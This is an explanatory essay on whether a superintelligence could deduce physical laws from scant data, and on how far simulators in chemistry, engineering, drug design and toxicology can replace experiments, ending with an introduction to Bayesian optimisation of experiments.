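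Even fully understanding a disease's genetic cause may not lead quickly to a treatment. In the 1950s, long before anyone could sequence a genome, biologists found exactly which change in haemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, causes sickle-cell disease. The first approved CRISPR treatment was for that disease, but it came nearly 70 years later.

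## Could a superintelligence learn physical truths from very little data?

Geneticists can now collect data faster than they can interpret them. If people waste most of the evidence they already have, a much better mind might need very few experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made an extreme version of this argument in two essays in May 2008.

### The claim

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability, instead of one in a million. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits. Scientists work out that the bits may be a picture projected from five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. The senders live far more slowly than humans, and by the time they try to teach humanity their word for "rock", people have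 inferred much of the physics of the senders' universe.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be actively considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple," though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He thinks it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

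Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* offers Einstein as evidence that very little data can be enough. It argues that Einstein had almost no data showing where Newton's theory of gravity went wrong, apart from a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which he used only to check his answer. On this account, he reached that answer by noticing what the other laws of physics had in common and working out what a law of gravity with the same character would look like.

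### Counting bits

The mathematics partly supports Yudkowsky. Picking out one hypothesis from 2ᵏ equally likely ones takes k bits of information, so ten yes-or-no observations can be enough to find the right one among 1,024. This requires each observation to split the remaining hypotheses in half, which is the most a yes-or-no answer can be expected to do. If nine in ten of the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer each time, an observation yields only 0.47 bits on average, and the search takes at least 21 observations on average.

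Physical laws are short. If a law takes 1,000 bits to write down, 1,000 well-chosen bits of evidence could single it out from every other law of that length. By comparison, one uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains about 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives shorter ones more weight, and updates them all on the evidence. No real machine could carry it out in full, but it shows how far human scientists are from learning as much as possible from their data.

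However, most of the bits in a picture of an apple are about the apple. What matters is how differently two theories predict the data:

New odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If two theories give the data the same probability, the data leave the odds between them unchanged. Statisticians say that such data do not identify the right theory. More data of the same kind won't help, and more thought can help only by changing the odds assigned before seeing the data.

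Even in Yudkowsky's story, the scientists need very little data but have to wait ten years for the data they need to choose between theories. A planet full of Einsteins works for years on the first picture and still has two leading theories, the five-dimensional space and a cellular automaton (a grid whose cells change according to simple rules). The first 128 bits of the second picture count heavily against the automaton, and the third picture forces a major change to the surviving theory.

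### What the webcam cannot see

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the apple example in *could a superintelligence deduce*. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift more than those at its edges, and some disappear round one side as others appear on the other. These changes suggest to the machine that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. Each later frame adds less, because it mostly confirms what the earlier ones showed.

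In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but nobody would see this by watching two apples fall side by side. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently because of a slip in converting force to acceleration, but both distances are too small to see.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

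The video also fits many other explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or things might simply speed up unless something stops them. To reach Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lay far below the picture. It would also need evidence that gravity weakens with distance, but the Earth's pull changes by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop, which is too little for a webcam to measure. The difference between general relativity and Newton's theory is even smaller, something like one part in a billion.

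titotal's last point is that the example pictures in the essay came from computer graphics. No law of gravity had shaped the apple or the grass, so a machine that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but not without them.

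### Is general relativity the simpler theory?

Some commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) dispute that Newton's theory should be the default. Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same fall, so the choice depends on which is simpler. They argue that Newton's formula is easier to calculate with, but Einstein's equation is also short for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces, and that flat space seems to need no explanation only because people are used to it. titotal concedes that general relativity was the natural choice for Einstein, who also knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but maintains that it would not be for a machine that has seen three pictures.

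Another commenter argues that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples, since they depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. A powerful enough machine could search for simple laws that lead to a world with apples. This is the best defence of Yudkowsky's claim, because it uses facts about the apple unrelated to its fall. But the search would take an enormous amount of computation, and the machine would first have to establish that the apple was a real fruit and not a drawing.

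A hypothesis about a video must also include what one commenter calls bridge rules, which connect the laws of physics to the pixels. These rules must specify that there is a camera on a planet with apples. According to another commenter, Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits, but the bridge rules could be far longer. An ideal reasoner that had seen only a few frames might therefore prefer a more complicated law that needed simpler bridge rules.

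If Yudkowsky means only that general relativity would be somewhere on the machine's list of possible theories, he may be right, since a machine that considered every short theory would include it. Having the right theory on the list early helps scientists choose their next experiment, but they still have to do the experiment. One of his defenders declines to defend the claim about three frames and says that Yudkowsky sometimes claims more than his larger point needs. Another argues that a few images could plausibly hold enough information for a superintelligence to work out a decent model of its world.

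### How many interventions are enough?

Correlation alone doesn't show which of two things causes the other. Suppose two genes are always active together. The first may switch on the second, or the reverse. Without further assumptions about how the genes work, both explanations predict the same correlation, however many cells a biologist measures. To tell them apart, the biologist has to intervene by setting the activity of one gene at random and seeing whether the other responds.

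*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first presented in 2005) gives the number of randomised experiments needed to find all the causal relations among N variables. Randomising a variable stops its usual causes from influencing it but preserves its effects on other variables. If researchers randomise X and Y responds, X affects Y. If Y does not respond, either Y affects X or there is no direct link between them, so researchers must test the pair again.

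A biologist might study three genes, A, B and C, where B affects A and both affect C. The biologist doesn't know this and begins with an unlucky choice.

1. The biologist randomises C. Neither A nor B responds, so C affects neither of them. A and B are still correlated, so one of them affects the other.
2. The biologist randomises A. C responds, so A affects C. B does not respond, so B must affect A. B and C are still correlated even though A is now random, and step 1 showed that C does not affect B, so B affects C.

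There are 25 possible causal diagrams for three variables, and two experiments have singled out the right one. The general results are:

| Variables | Randomising one at a time | Randomising any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| N (more than 2) | N − 1 | log₂N + 1, with log₂N rounded down |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 19,999 | 15 |

These numbers of experiments are always sufficient, and in the worst case they are necessary. If researchers can randomise only one variable at a time, choosing each experiment more cleverly cannot reduce the worst case below N − 1. For the 20,000 or so human genes that code for proteins, the difference between 19,999 experiments and 15 comes from how many genes the laboratory can randomise at once, not from how well anyone reasons. If it could randomise eight at once, the method in the paper would take 6,249 experiments.

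The theorem limits the number of experiments but not the number of rounds. A laboratory can plan all the experiments in advance and, with enough equipment, run them at the same time. A causal puzzle that reasoning alone cannot solve may therefore take only one round of experiments.

The assumptions are strict. The variables must have no hidden common causes and no feedback, in which a variable affects itself through others. The sample must be unbiased, and each experiment must reveal every correlation without error, which in practice takes many repeats. Eberhardt and colleagues suspected that hidden causes would raise the requirement only to N single experiments, but they had not proved it. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments. Someone who already knows that rainfall affects crops, and not the reverse, has one less causal link to test. A superintelligence would save experiments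 mainly by extracting such knowledge from old results.

### Mercury, Neptune and Vulcan

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be for its gravity to cause the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on their first night of searching, within one degree of his predicted position. This is about as close as science has come to discovering an object by thought alone, but the calculation relied on decades of observations of Uranus.

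The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun also moves round faster than Newton's theory predicts, by what later turned out to be about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, and the supposed planet became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and some reported seeing it, but it did not exist. The reasoning was much the same as for Neptune, but an unexpected motion could come from an unseen mass or from a mistake in the law of gravity, and astronomers could find out which only by looking.

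A wrong law could also explain Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the anomaly would disappear if gravity weakened with the 2.00000016th power of distance instead of the square. Mercury's orbit could not rule out this law. Better calculations of the Moon's orbit later did, though a superintelligence might have noticed the conflict sooner.

Einstein found the answer in 1915, though not quite as Yudkowsky first described. A commenter on *Einstein's Speed* pointed out that Einstein had worked on a wrong version of the theory from 1913 to 1915, and gave it up partly because it explained only about half of Mercury's anomaly. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. Einstein also relied on a great deal of older evidence, including precise tests showing that objects of every kind fall at the same rate. The philosopher of science John D. Norton finds both sudden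 insight and slow, systematic work in Einstein's major discoveries.

Einstein still needed very few new observations, and a better mind might have avoided his two-year detour. But he is an unrepresentative example. Yudkowsky himself warns that people remember those who reasoned correctly from little evidence, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. Another commenter notes that theoretical particle physicists have been trying to reason in Einstein's style for decades, mostly with less success.

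An example from particle physics, where Amodei mentioned a shortage of accelerator data, shows why. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reported a small excess of pairs of photons that might have come from a new particle. Theorists wrote roughly 500 papers trying to explain it. In August 2016, more data showed that the excess was a statistical fluke.

If string theory is right, the information needed to identify our physical laws could be small but hard to obtain. By a common estimate, the theory allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ different sets of laws, so choosing one would take only about 1,660 bits, less than a page of text. But many of the differences between them would show up only at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator, and physicists don't know how to calculate most of the others. A superintelligence might manage the calculations, and perhaps find that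 existing measurements rule out nearly every version. But it could not calculate the result of a collision that nobody had produced if existing evidence left that result open.

### Do trained models find the laws?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits well has learned the law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Because an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, they included two correct forces from each test system, leaving only the effect of distance to work out.

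The model still failed. A program that searched for the formula best matching the model's predicted forces found a different one for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19 × mass)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the forces predicted by a simple method that was given the planets' true positions, velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's positions at 450 times and the correct force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other forces were poor, though this was a small test of models that are now old.

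*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found some reasons for the failure. The original model treated positions as 7,000 unrelated labels in each direction, so it had to learn from scratch which labels stood for nearby positions. Liu and colleagues gave new models the actual coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not grow, and varied how many past positions each model could see.

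| Past positions visible | Match to Newton's forces (R²) | Match to the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 1 would mean that researchers could read the quantity perfectly from the model's internal activity. When given a long history of positions, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, but when given only two, it had to calculate something like a force. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the less general theory. Both theories describe a single planet's orbit correctly, and the model arrived at something closer to Newton's because people who already knew the answer limited it to two positions.

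Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such tests. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) warns that invasive changes to a model can corrupt the physics it has learned, which is a possible objection to testing a model by retraining it.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that could run experiments, whereas the models above could only watch. It used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as gravity that fades unusually fast or forces that reverse over time. A model chose where to place particles and how fast to launch them, saw noisy records of their motion, and after several rounds had to explain the law and predict new motions. The best of 11 models passed about half the worlds. The models consistently failed when something important was hidden, such as an invisible type of particle or an extra dimension.

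The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. Open-source models did about as well with randomly chosen experiments as with experiments they chose themselves. Wiemann and colleagues also cite an analysis of AI reasoning in eight scientific fields, which found that the models ignored evidence in 68% of cases.

Experiments in a simulated world are nearly instant, so these failures come from poor reasoning and poor choice of experiments, not from slow laboratories. They show that the AI models of early 2026 were far from Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, but they do not show what the limits of a superintelligence would be.

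### Why organisms are harder

Fundamental physics is the best case for learning from little data. Its laws are short and, as far as anyone can tell, the same everywhere, so measurements of Mercury's orbit can test a theory of gravity that also applies to a falling apple. Biology requires more data because living things are the product of billions of years of accidents. Suppose each of 20,000 genes is controlled by ten others. Specifying which ten takes about 121 bits per gene, or 2.4 million bits in all. The laws of physics take perhaps 500. Describing how strong each genetic effect is and how it varies between types of cell would take still more bits.

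A genome easily supplies many of those bits, and comparing genomes supplies more, but a gene's sequence doesn't show everything the gene does in a living body. Organisms also violate the assumptions behind the theorem on interventions, because cells are full of feedback and biologists usually measure only some of the molecules that matter. Results in some organisms may not hold in others, as with the compound that lengthened the lives of some worms and shortened those of others.

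Biologists have sometimes learned a lot from very little data. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA from a few X-ray measurements, the known proportions of its bases and the rules of chemistry. The structure had to obey physics, which left few possibilities.

Crick then tried to deduce the genetic code, which determines how DNA's four bases specify the 20 amino acids in proteins. Three bases in a row allow 64 combinations. In 1957 he and two colleagues proposed that cells use only a set of combinations chosen so that reading from the wrong starting place always gives nonsense. That rules out the four that repeat a single base, such as AAA. The other 60 fall into groups of three, such as AAC, ACA and CAA, and a cell can use only one from each group, which leaves exactly 20. The theory was simple and explained why there are 20 amino acids, but it was wrong.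 In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a cell extract a strand of RNA made of a single repeated base. The extract produced a chain of one amino acid, using a combination that Crick's theory had ruled out. Biologists needed another five years of experiments to work out the rest of the code.

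## Which sciences have simulators good enough to replace experiments?

Crick had to guess at the genetic code because nobody could calculate how a cell reads RNA. In some other fields, scientists know the relevant equations, and a computer can predict what an experiment would show before anyone runs it. With an accurate enough simulator, scientists wouldn't have to wait for the experiment at all.

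Scientists can replace an experiment with a simulator only if they know the equations that govern the system and have enough computing power to solve them at the scale that matters, such as a whole wing or a whole cell. They also need measured values for the quantities in the equations, such as the viscosity of air, and they need to have checked the simulator against experiments in conditions similar to those where they plan to use it. Simulations therefore depend on earlier experiments. DeBardeleben expects measurements, including old ones, to become more valuable as simulation expands, because they establish where scientists can trust the results.

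The table runs roughly from the strongest simulators to the weakest.

| Field | Are the equations known? | Main weakness | What people still test physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | Yes | Too many possible inputs to simulate them all | Every new chip |
| Aerodynamics | Yes | Turbulence costs too much to compute in full | Late designs in wind tunnels, then aircraft in flight |
| Nuclear weapons | Mostly | No new explosions to check against | Parts and materials |
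| Molecules and crystals | Yes | Affordable methods are approximate | Whether a substance can exist, and its properties |
| Drug–protein binding | Yes | Forces are approximate, and proteins move | Binding, then effects in cells, animals and people |
| Toxicology | Mostly not | A drug can do harm in many ways | Most effects on organs and unborn children |
| Whole cells and organisms | Mostly not | Thousands of unmeasured quantities | Nearly everything |

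### Circuits, aircraft and nuclear weapons

Engineers design chips almost entirely by simulation. Programs such as SPICE, which dates from the 1970s, calculate the currents and voltages in a circuit from transistor behaviour that manufacturers have measured on test wafers. Even so, in a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured.

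Faulty logic, rather than faulty physics, was the most common cause of failure. Intel's Pentium chip had such a fault in 1994. It gave slightly wrong answers to about one in nine billion random divisions, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Simulating one of the affected divisions would have revealed the fault, but engineers can simulate only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

In aerodynamics the equations are just as well known, but the computation is much harder. The air around an airliner contains eddies of every size from metres to fractions of a millimetre. Simulating every eddy takes roughly a thousand times as much computation if the aircraft is ten times larger or faster. Engineers therefore represent the small eddies with formulas fitted to measurements. Good programs come within a few per cent of the drag measured at cruising speed, but are much less reliable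 when a wing is close to stalling.

Airflow simulations are accurate enough to have replaced a lot of wind-tunnel work. Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and only around ten for the 787 a generation later. It still flew 787 test aircraft for 20 months before regulators certified the design.

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, after more than a thousand tests. Its weapons laboratories now combine simulations with data from the old tests and new experiments on parts and materials to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. In some of these experiments, scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The accuracy of the weapon simulations is secret.

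The National Ignition Facility in California offers a public test of similar simulations. It uses lasers to crush pellets of fusion fuel, and its scientists expected to get more energy from the fuel than the lasers delivered by 2012. Early shots released several times less energy than the simulations predicted, and the facility reached its goal only in December 2022. Earlier experiments had barely covered the conditions the fuel was in. Simulations of existing weapons are more reliable because they stay close to designs that scientists have exploded.

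### Calculating molecules and crystals

The Schrödinger equation describes the electrons that hold atoms together, so in principle it predicts nearly all of chemistry. But the computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*). Most chemists instead use density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. Describing ten electrons together takes 30 coordinates, but electron density depends on only three, however many electrons there are. Doubling the number of electrons makes a basic DFT calculation take about eight times as much computation.

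Density functional theory (DFT) would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons affect one another. Nobody knows it, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximate functionals. Husistein and Reiher (2026), in *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry*, report that more than 90% of quantum-chemistry calculations use DFT. They also point out that users cannot improve its accuracy step by step and often rely on a "gut feeling" about which functional to trust.

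The size of the error depends on the functional and on what chemists are calculating. PBE is a functional that needs little compute and that materials scientists have used for decades, and r²SCAN is a newer one that needs more.

| Property | Sample | Average error with PBE | Average error with r²SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of forming a compound from its elements | 1,234 compounds | 164 meV per atom | 87 meV per atom |
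| Energy of breaking a compound into other compounds | 646 reactions | 70 meV per atom | 59 meV per atom (SCAN, its predecessor) |
| Band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to conduct | 24 solids | 1.66 eV | 1.26 eV |

The formation energies come from *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The reaction energies come from earlier work cited in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026). Chemists usually want errors below 1 kcal/mol, or about 43 meV, and none of these averages meets that standard.

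*Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development* (2026) describes using AI agents to revise the density functional r²SCAN. The revised version reduced the band-gap error to 0.96 eV, but a random search did nearly as well, at 1.02 eV. HSE06, an established functional that requires more computation, was off by 0.66 eV.

Errors of this size can change which substances appear to be stable. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other substances with the same atoms has lower energy, and these energy differences are often small. Huang and colleagues found that PBE puts iron oxide, the main component of rust and many iron ores, 17 meV per atom above the stable limit, which implies that it should tend to turn into something else. PBE also predicts the wrong main product when barium oxide reacts with titanium dioxide, whereas r²SCAN gets both cases right.

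DFT may become more accurate. Luise and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to approximate DFT's unknown functional. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, calculated with methods that take much more computation than DFT but usually match experiments to within 1 kcal/mol. Skala's average error on a standard set of chemical problems is 2.8 kcal/mol, lower than that of leading conventional functionals that take more computation. Its error has fallen as the training data have grown. The benchmark doesn't cover chemistry involving metals such as iron, for which accurate training data are harder to produce.

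### Potentials trained on calculations

DFT is too slow to follow thousands of moving atoms for long. A trained potential is a neural network that learns from many DFT calculations to predict energies and forces from atomic positions. It usually calculates the total energy by adding up a contribution from each atom, which depends only on neighbours within a fixed distance. Doubling the number of atoms therefore only doubles the computation. However, the simplest versions ignore electrical forces between distant atoms.

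The OMat24 training set contains about 118 million DFT calculations on inorganic materials, covering 89 elements, according to *Zatom-2* (2026). *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its counterpart for molecules has more than 140 million calculations, which took billions of processor-hours. Meta produced both sets and combined them with three others to train UMA, a general model, on about half a billion structures. Another set, Open Polymers 2026, followed in March 2026. Husistein and Reiher expect chemists to stop using DFT as their main method within a decade because models like UMA are much faster.

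A trained potential inherits the errors of the method that produced its training data. Huang and colleagues trained a model to correct PBE energies to match r²SCAN, and it came within 14 meV per atom on average. r²SCAN itself differs from experiment by 87 meV per atom, so a model that matched it perfectly would still be off by that much. A model with a low average error can also be wrong about which crystals are stable. This one predicted that a compound of molybdenum and chlorine was stable, although r²SCAN puts it 116 meV per atom above the stability limit.

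*UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested such models against measurements of about 1,500 minerals. UMA's densities were wrong by 5.3% on average, while the paper gives 2–3% as the error acceptable in practice. PBE alone could account for much of that error. For a set of simple solids, its typical error in the length of a crystal's repeating unit is 0.08 ångströms, which would change the density by about 5% if the unit were 5 ångströms long.

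UMA did far worse on stiffness, with an average error of 79% in Young's modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists stretching. DFT's own errors are too small to explain this. The models are trained to predict energies and forces, but stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as the atoms move, and small errors in the forces can cause large errors in that rate.

A model can also estimate how far its predictions are from experimental results. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained potentials on five versions of DFT and calibrated the combination against measurements of 222 molecules and 44 solids. They then simulated 21 liquids, most of them molten metals. The predictions tended to be worse where the versions disagreed more, so a laboratory could use the disagreement to decide which results to check first. Disagreement is a less reliable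 guide when every version makes the same mistake.

Better training data would reduce the error that models inherit from it. *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning* (2026) describes taking models trained on OMat24 and training them further on MAD-1.6, a smaller set of r²SCAN calculations. This gives the models the variety of the large set and the accuracy of the small one, but they are still trained to reproduce calculations rather than experimental measurements.

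### How strongly a drug binds

Drug designers want to know how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Binding strength depends exponentially on energy, so a small error in the energy matters a lot:

Error in binding strength = exp(error in energy / RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1.4 kcal/mol gives exp(2.36), or a factor of about ten. If a simulation with that error predicts that a drug will bind half of its target molecules at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the true concentration could be 1 or 100 nanomolar. An error of 1 kcal/mol, the usual standard for chemical accuracy, still gives a factor of about five.

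The best methods for predicting how strongly a molecule binds to a protein compare two similar molecules. The simulation gradually turns one into the other, once inside the protein and once in water, and the difference between the energies of the two changes shows which molecule binds more strongly. In a test on 482 such changes, an open-source method and a leading commercial one were both off by about 0.87 kcal/mol on average, or about a factor of four in binding strength.

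Measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins vary too. *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* compared molecules that laboratories had tested by more than one technique. It found that simulations can agree with experiments nearly as well as experiments agree with each other, if the protein and drug structures are carefully prepared. The study comes from Schrödinger, a company that sells the software. Machine-learned potentials may improve accuracy further. In *Evaluating Electrostatic Embedding MLIP/MM for Relative Binding Free Energy Calculations* (2026), one of them improved every measure of accuracy for the protein TYK2.

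Simulating how a drug binds to a protein is one of the best cases for replacing an experiment, but its scope is narrow. The simulation needs a reliable structure of the protein and works best for molecules similar to ones chemists have already tested. It cannot show whether blocking the protein helps patients. The designers of the drug rentosertib could calculate how it might bind to its target protein, TNIK, but they needed a trial to find out whether people with scarred lungs would breathe better.

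### Toxicology, cells and organisms

Toxicologists have no single set of equations to solve, because a drug can damage the body in many ways. Simulators work best when the harm has a well-understood mechanism. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated how 62 drugs affect the electrical activity of human heart cells, and predicted with 89% accuracy which can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Comparable studies in rabbits were up to 75% accurate. The simulation needed laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug blocks the channels that carry electric current into and out of the cells.

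Simulating everything in a cell is far harder. In 2012 researchers at Stanford published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, using data from more than 900 papers. For 79% of the genes, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without them. Simulating one cell division took about ten hours, roughly as long as the real one, so the model saved little time unless researchers ran many copies at once. A human cell has about 40 times as many genes, and biologists have not measured most of the reaction rates such a model would need. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models directly on experimental measurements of cells' responses, but they have to run those experiments first.

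Simulating a whole person works only for narrow questions. Drug companies can represent the body as a set of connected organs and calculate how much of a drug reaches the blood, usually to within a factor of two. They have no comparable method for predicting whether a new drug will slow Alzheimer's disease, because nobody understands the disease well enough to write equations for it.

### What regulators accept

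The FDA, the US drug regulator, already accepts simulated evidence for some narrow questions. In 2008 it accepted a simulator with 300 virtual patients in place of animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes. When it approved the cancer drug ibrutinib in 2013, the drug's label included simulated interactions with other drugs that the company had not yet tested in people. Scientists had first checked the simulation against trials of stronger interactions. International guidelines also let companies conclude, without a test on bacteria, that an impurity in a drug is unlikely to damage DNA if two computer models find no warning signs in its structure. One model must be based on expert rules and the other on statistics.

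In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to reduce animal testing, beginning with antibody drugs. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) from NAVS, an advocacy group that opposes animal experiments, the agency aimed to make animal tests "the exception, not the norm" within three to five years. The FDA's review of the first year, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), reports that there are validated ways to test without animals for skin allergies and for impurities that damage DNA, but not for harm to unborn children or harm from long-term use.

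The most concrete change so far is to tests of antibodies on monkeys and other primates. Under draft guidance from December 2025, companies can often replace a six-month study with a three-month one and a review of the other evidence, which may include simulations. That would cut three months from a process that takes up to nine years. A typical programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, so using none would save at most about $7 million of the $650–750 million total cost.

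Many of the new methods are not simulations. Computer methods made up 49% of the alternatives that companies submitted over 15 years, and tests on cells or tissues made up another 44%. These tests may be more relevant to people than animal tests are, but they still need a wet lab. The plan's first approved AI tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies from patients in clinical trials, and it doesn't simulate anything either.

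To show why it wants better tests, the FDA also cites a 2006 case in London in which six volunteers suffered life-threatening immune reactions to the antibody TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated doses up to 500 times higher. The antibody's target works differently in people. A more accurate simulation of monkeys would not have predicted the reactions, and a simulation of people could have done so only if it included this difference, which nobody had noticed. Scientists responded by developing tests that use human blood cells.

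The agency rates its progress on all eight of its goals as achieved or exceeded. That rating is generous, because one goal was an open database of toxicity results, which the agency has not finished building. In March 2026 it also published draft guidance on validating new methods, which asks developers to define exactly what they will use a method for and to show that the method is relevant to human biology. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* that the guidance covers both computer models and laboratory systems built from human cells. None of these changes lets a company use simulation alone to show that a new drug works.

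### Does a simulator have to be accurate?

A simulator that cannot replace an experiment may still show which experiments to skip. DeBardeleben argues that ruling out candidates this way makes the remaining time on scarce instruments more valuable. In the binding calculations, for example, a fourfold error makes it hard to choose between two drugs that differ twofold in binding strength, but it rarely hides a thousandfold difference.

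Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good. A simulator screens them all and passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, so the laboratory tests 80 good candidates and 495 bad ones. It finds 80 good candidates in 575 tests, whereas testing candidates at random would take about 8,000.

The advantage is less obvious when good candidates are rare. If only ten of the 10,000 are good, the same simulator sends eight of them to the laboratory along with about 500 bad ones, and more than 98% of the tests fail. Luise and colleagues say that, in practice, computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory and a large fraction of them fail. The laboratory still does far fewer tests than it would have without the simulator, but it needs a more accurate simulator for most of those tests to succeed.

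A bigger risk is that the simulator consistently rejects a certain type of good candidate. For example, a search that kept only the crystals PBE predicts to be stable would throw out iron oxide. Researchers can guard against this by keeping candidates that narrowly fail. Huang and colleagues list six compounds, including iron oxide, that are unstable according to PBE but stable according to r²SCAN and their corrected model. All six are within 50 meV per atom of the stability limit, so a search with that margin would keep them, but it would also test more bad candidates.

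Screening also doesn't shorten the tests that remain. A simulator that narrowed 10,000 possible drugs to ten would save years of laboratory work, but any of the ten that reached a Phase 3 trial like rentosertib's would still need 52 weeks of testing in patients.

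## How many experiments can better prediction and choice save?

A simulator can rule out candidates before anyone tests them in the laboratory. Once experiments begin, software can use each result to decide what to test next, which is called active learning. This could reduce the number of rounds a project needs. The published savings are large, but most are measured against choosing tests at random, and running fewer tests doesn't always save time.

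### Choosing the next experiment

The usual method of active learning in chemistry and materials science is Bayesian optimisation. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model to the results so far. For each untested option, the model predicts a result and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
2. Score each option, giving credit for both a high prediction and high uncertainty.
3. Run the experiment with the highest score.
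4. Add the result to the data and start again.

Suppose a chemist wants the temperature that gives the highest yield from a reaction and can choose 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120°C. Two experiments so far have given yields of 30% at 40°C and 70% at 80°C. The chemist uses a Gaussian process, a model in which similar temperatures give similar yields. Without any data, the model predicts a yield of 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between yields at temperatures d degrees apart is exp(−d²/800), which is 0.61 for a gap of 20 degrees and almost zero for a gap of 60. Each temperature's score is its predicted yield plus one standard deviation.

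| Temperature | Prediction | Score | Prediction after testing 100°C | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°C | 50.0 ± 11.9 | 61.9 | 45.6 ± 10.8 | 56.4 |
| 100°C | 63.8 ± 15.8 | 79.6 | Measured: 78 | – |
| 120°C | 53.1 ± 19.8 | 72.9 | 65.0 ± 14.8 | 79.8 |

The chemist tests 100°C, which has the highest score, and gets a yield of 78%. Because this is better than expected, the model raises its prediction for 120°C, the nearest untested temperature above it. The chemist tests 120°C next. Its predicted yield is 13 points below the best result so far, but it has a reasonable chance of beating that result, whereas 60°C has almost none.

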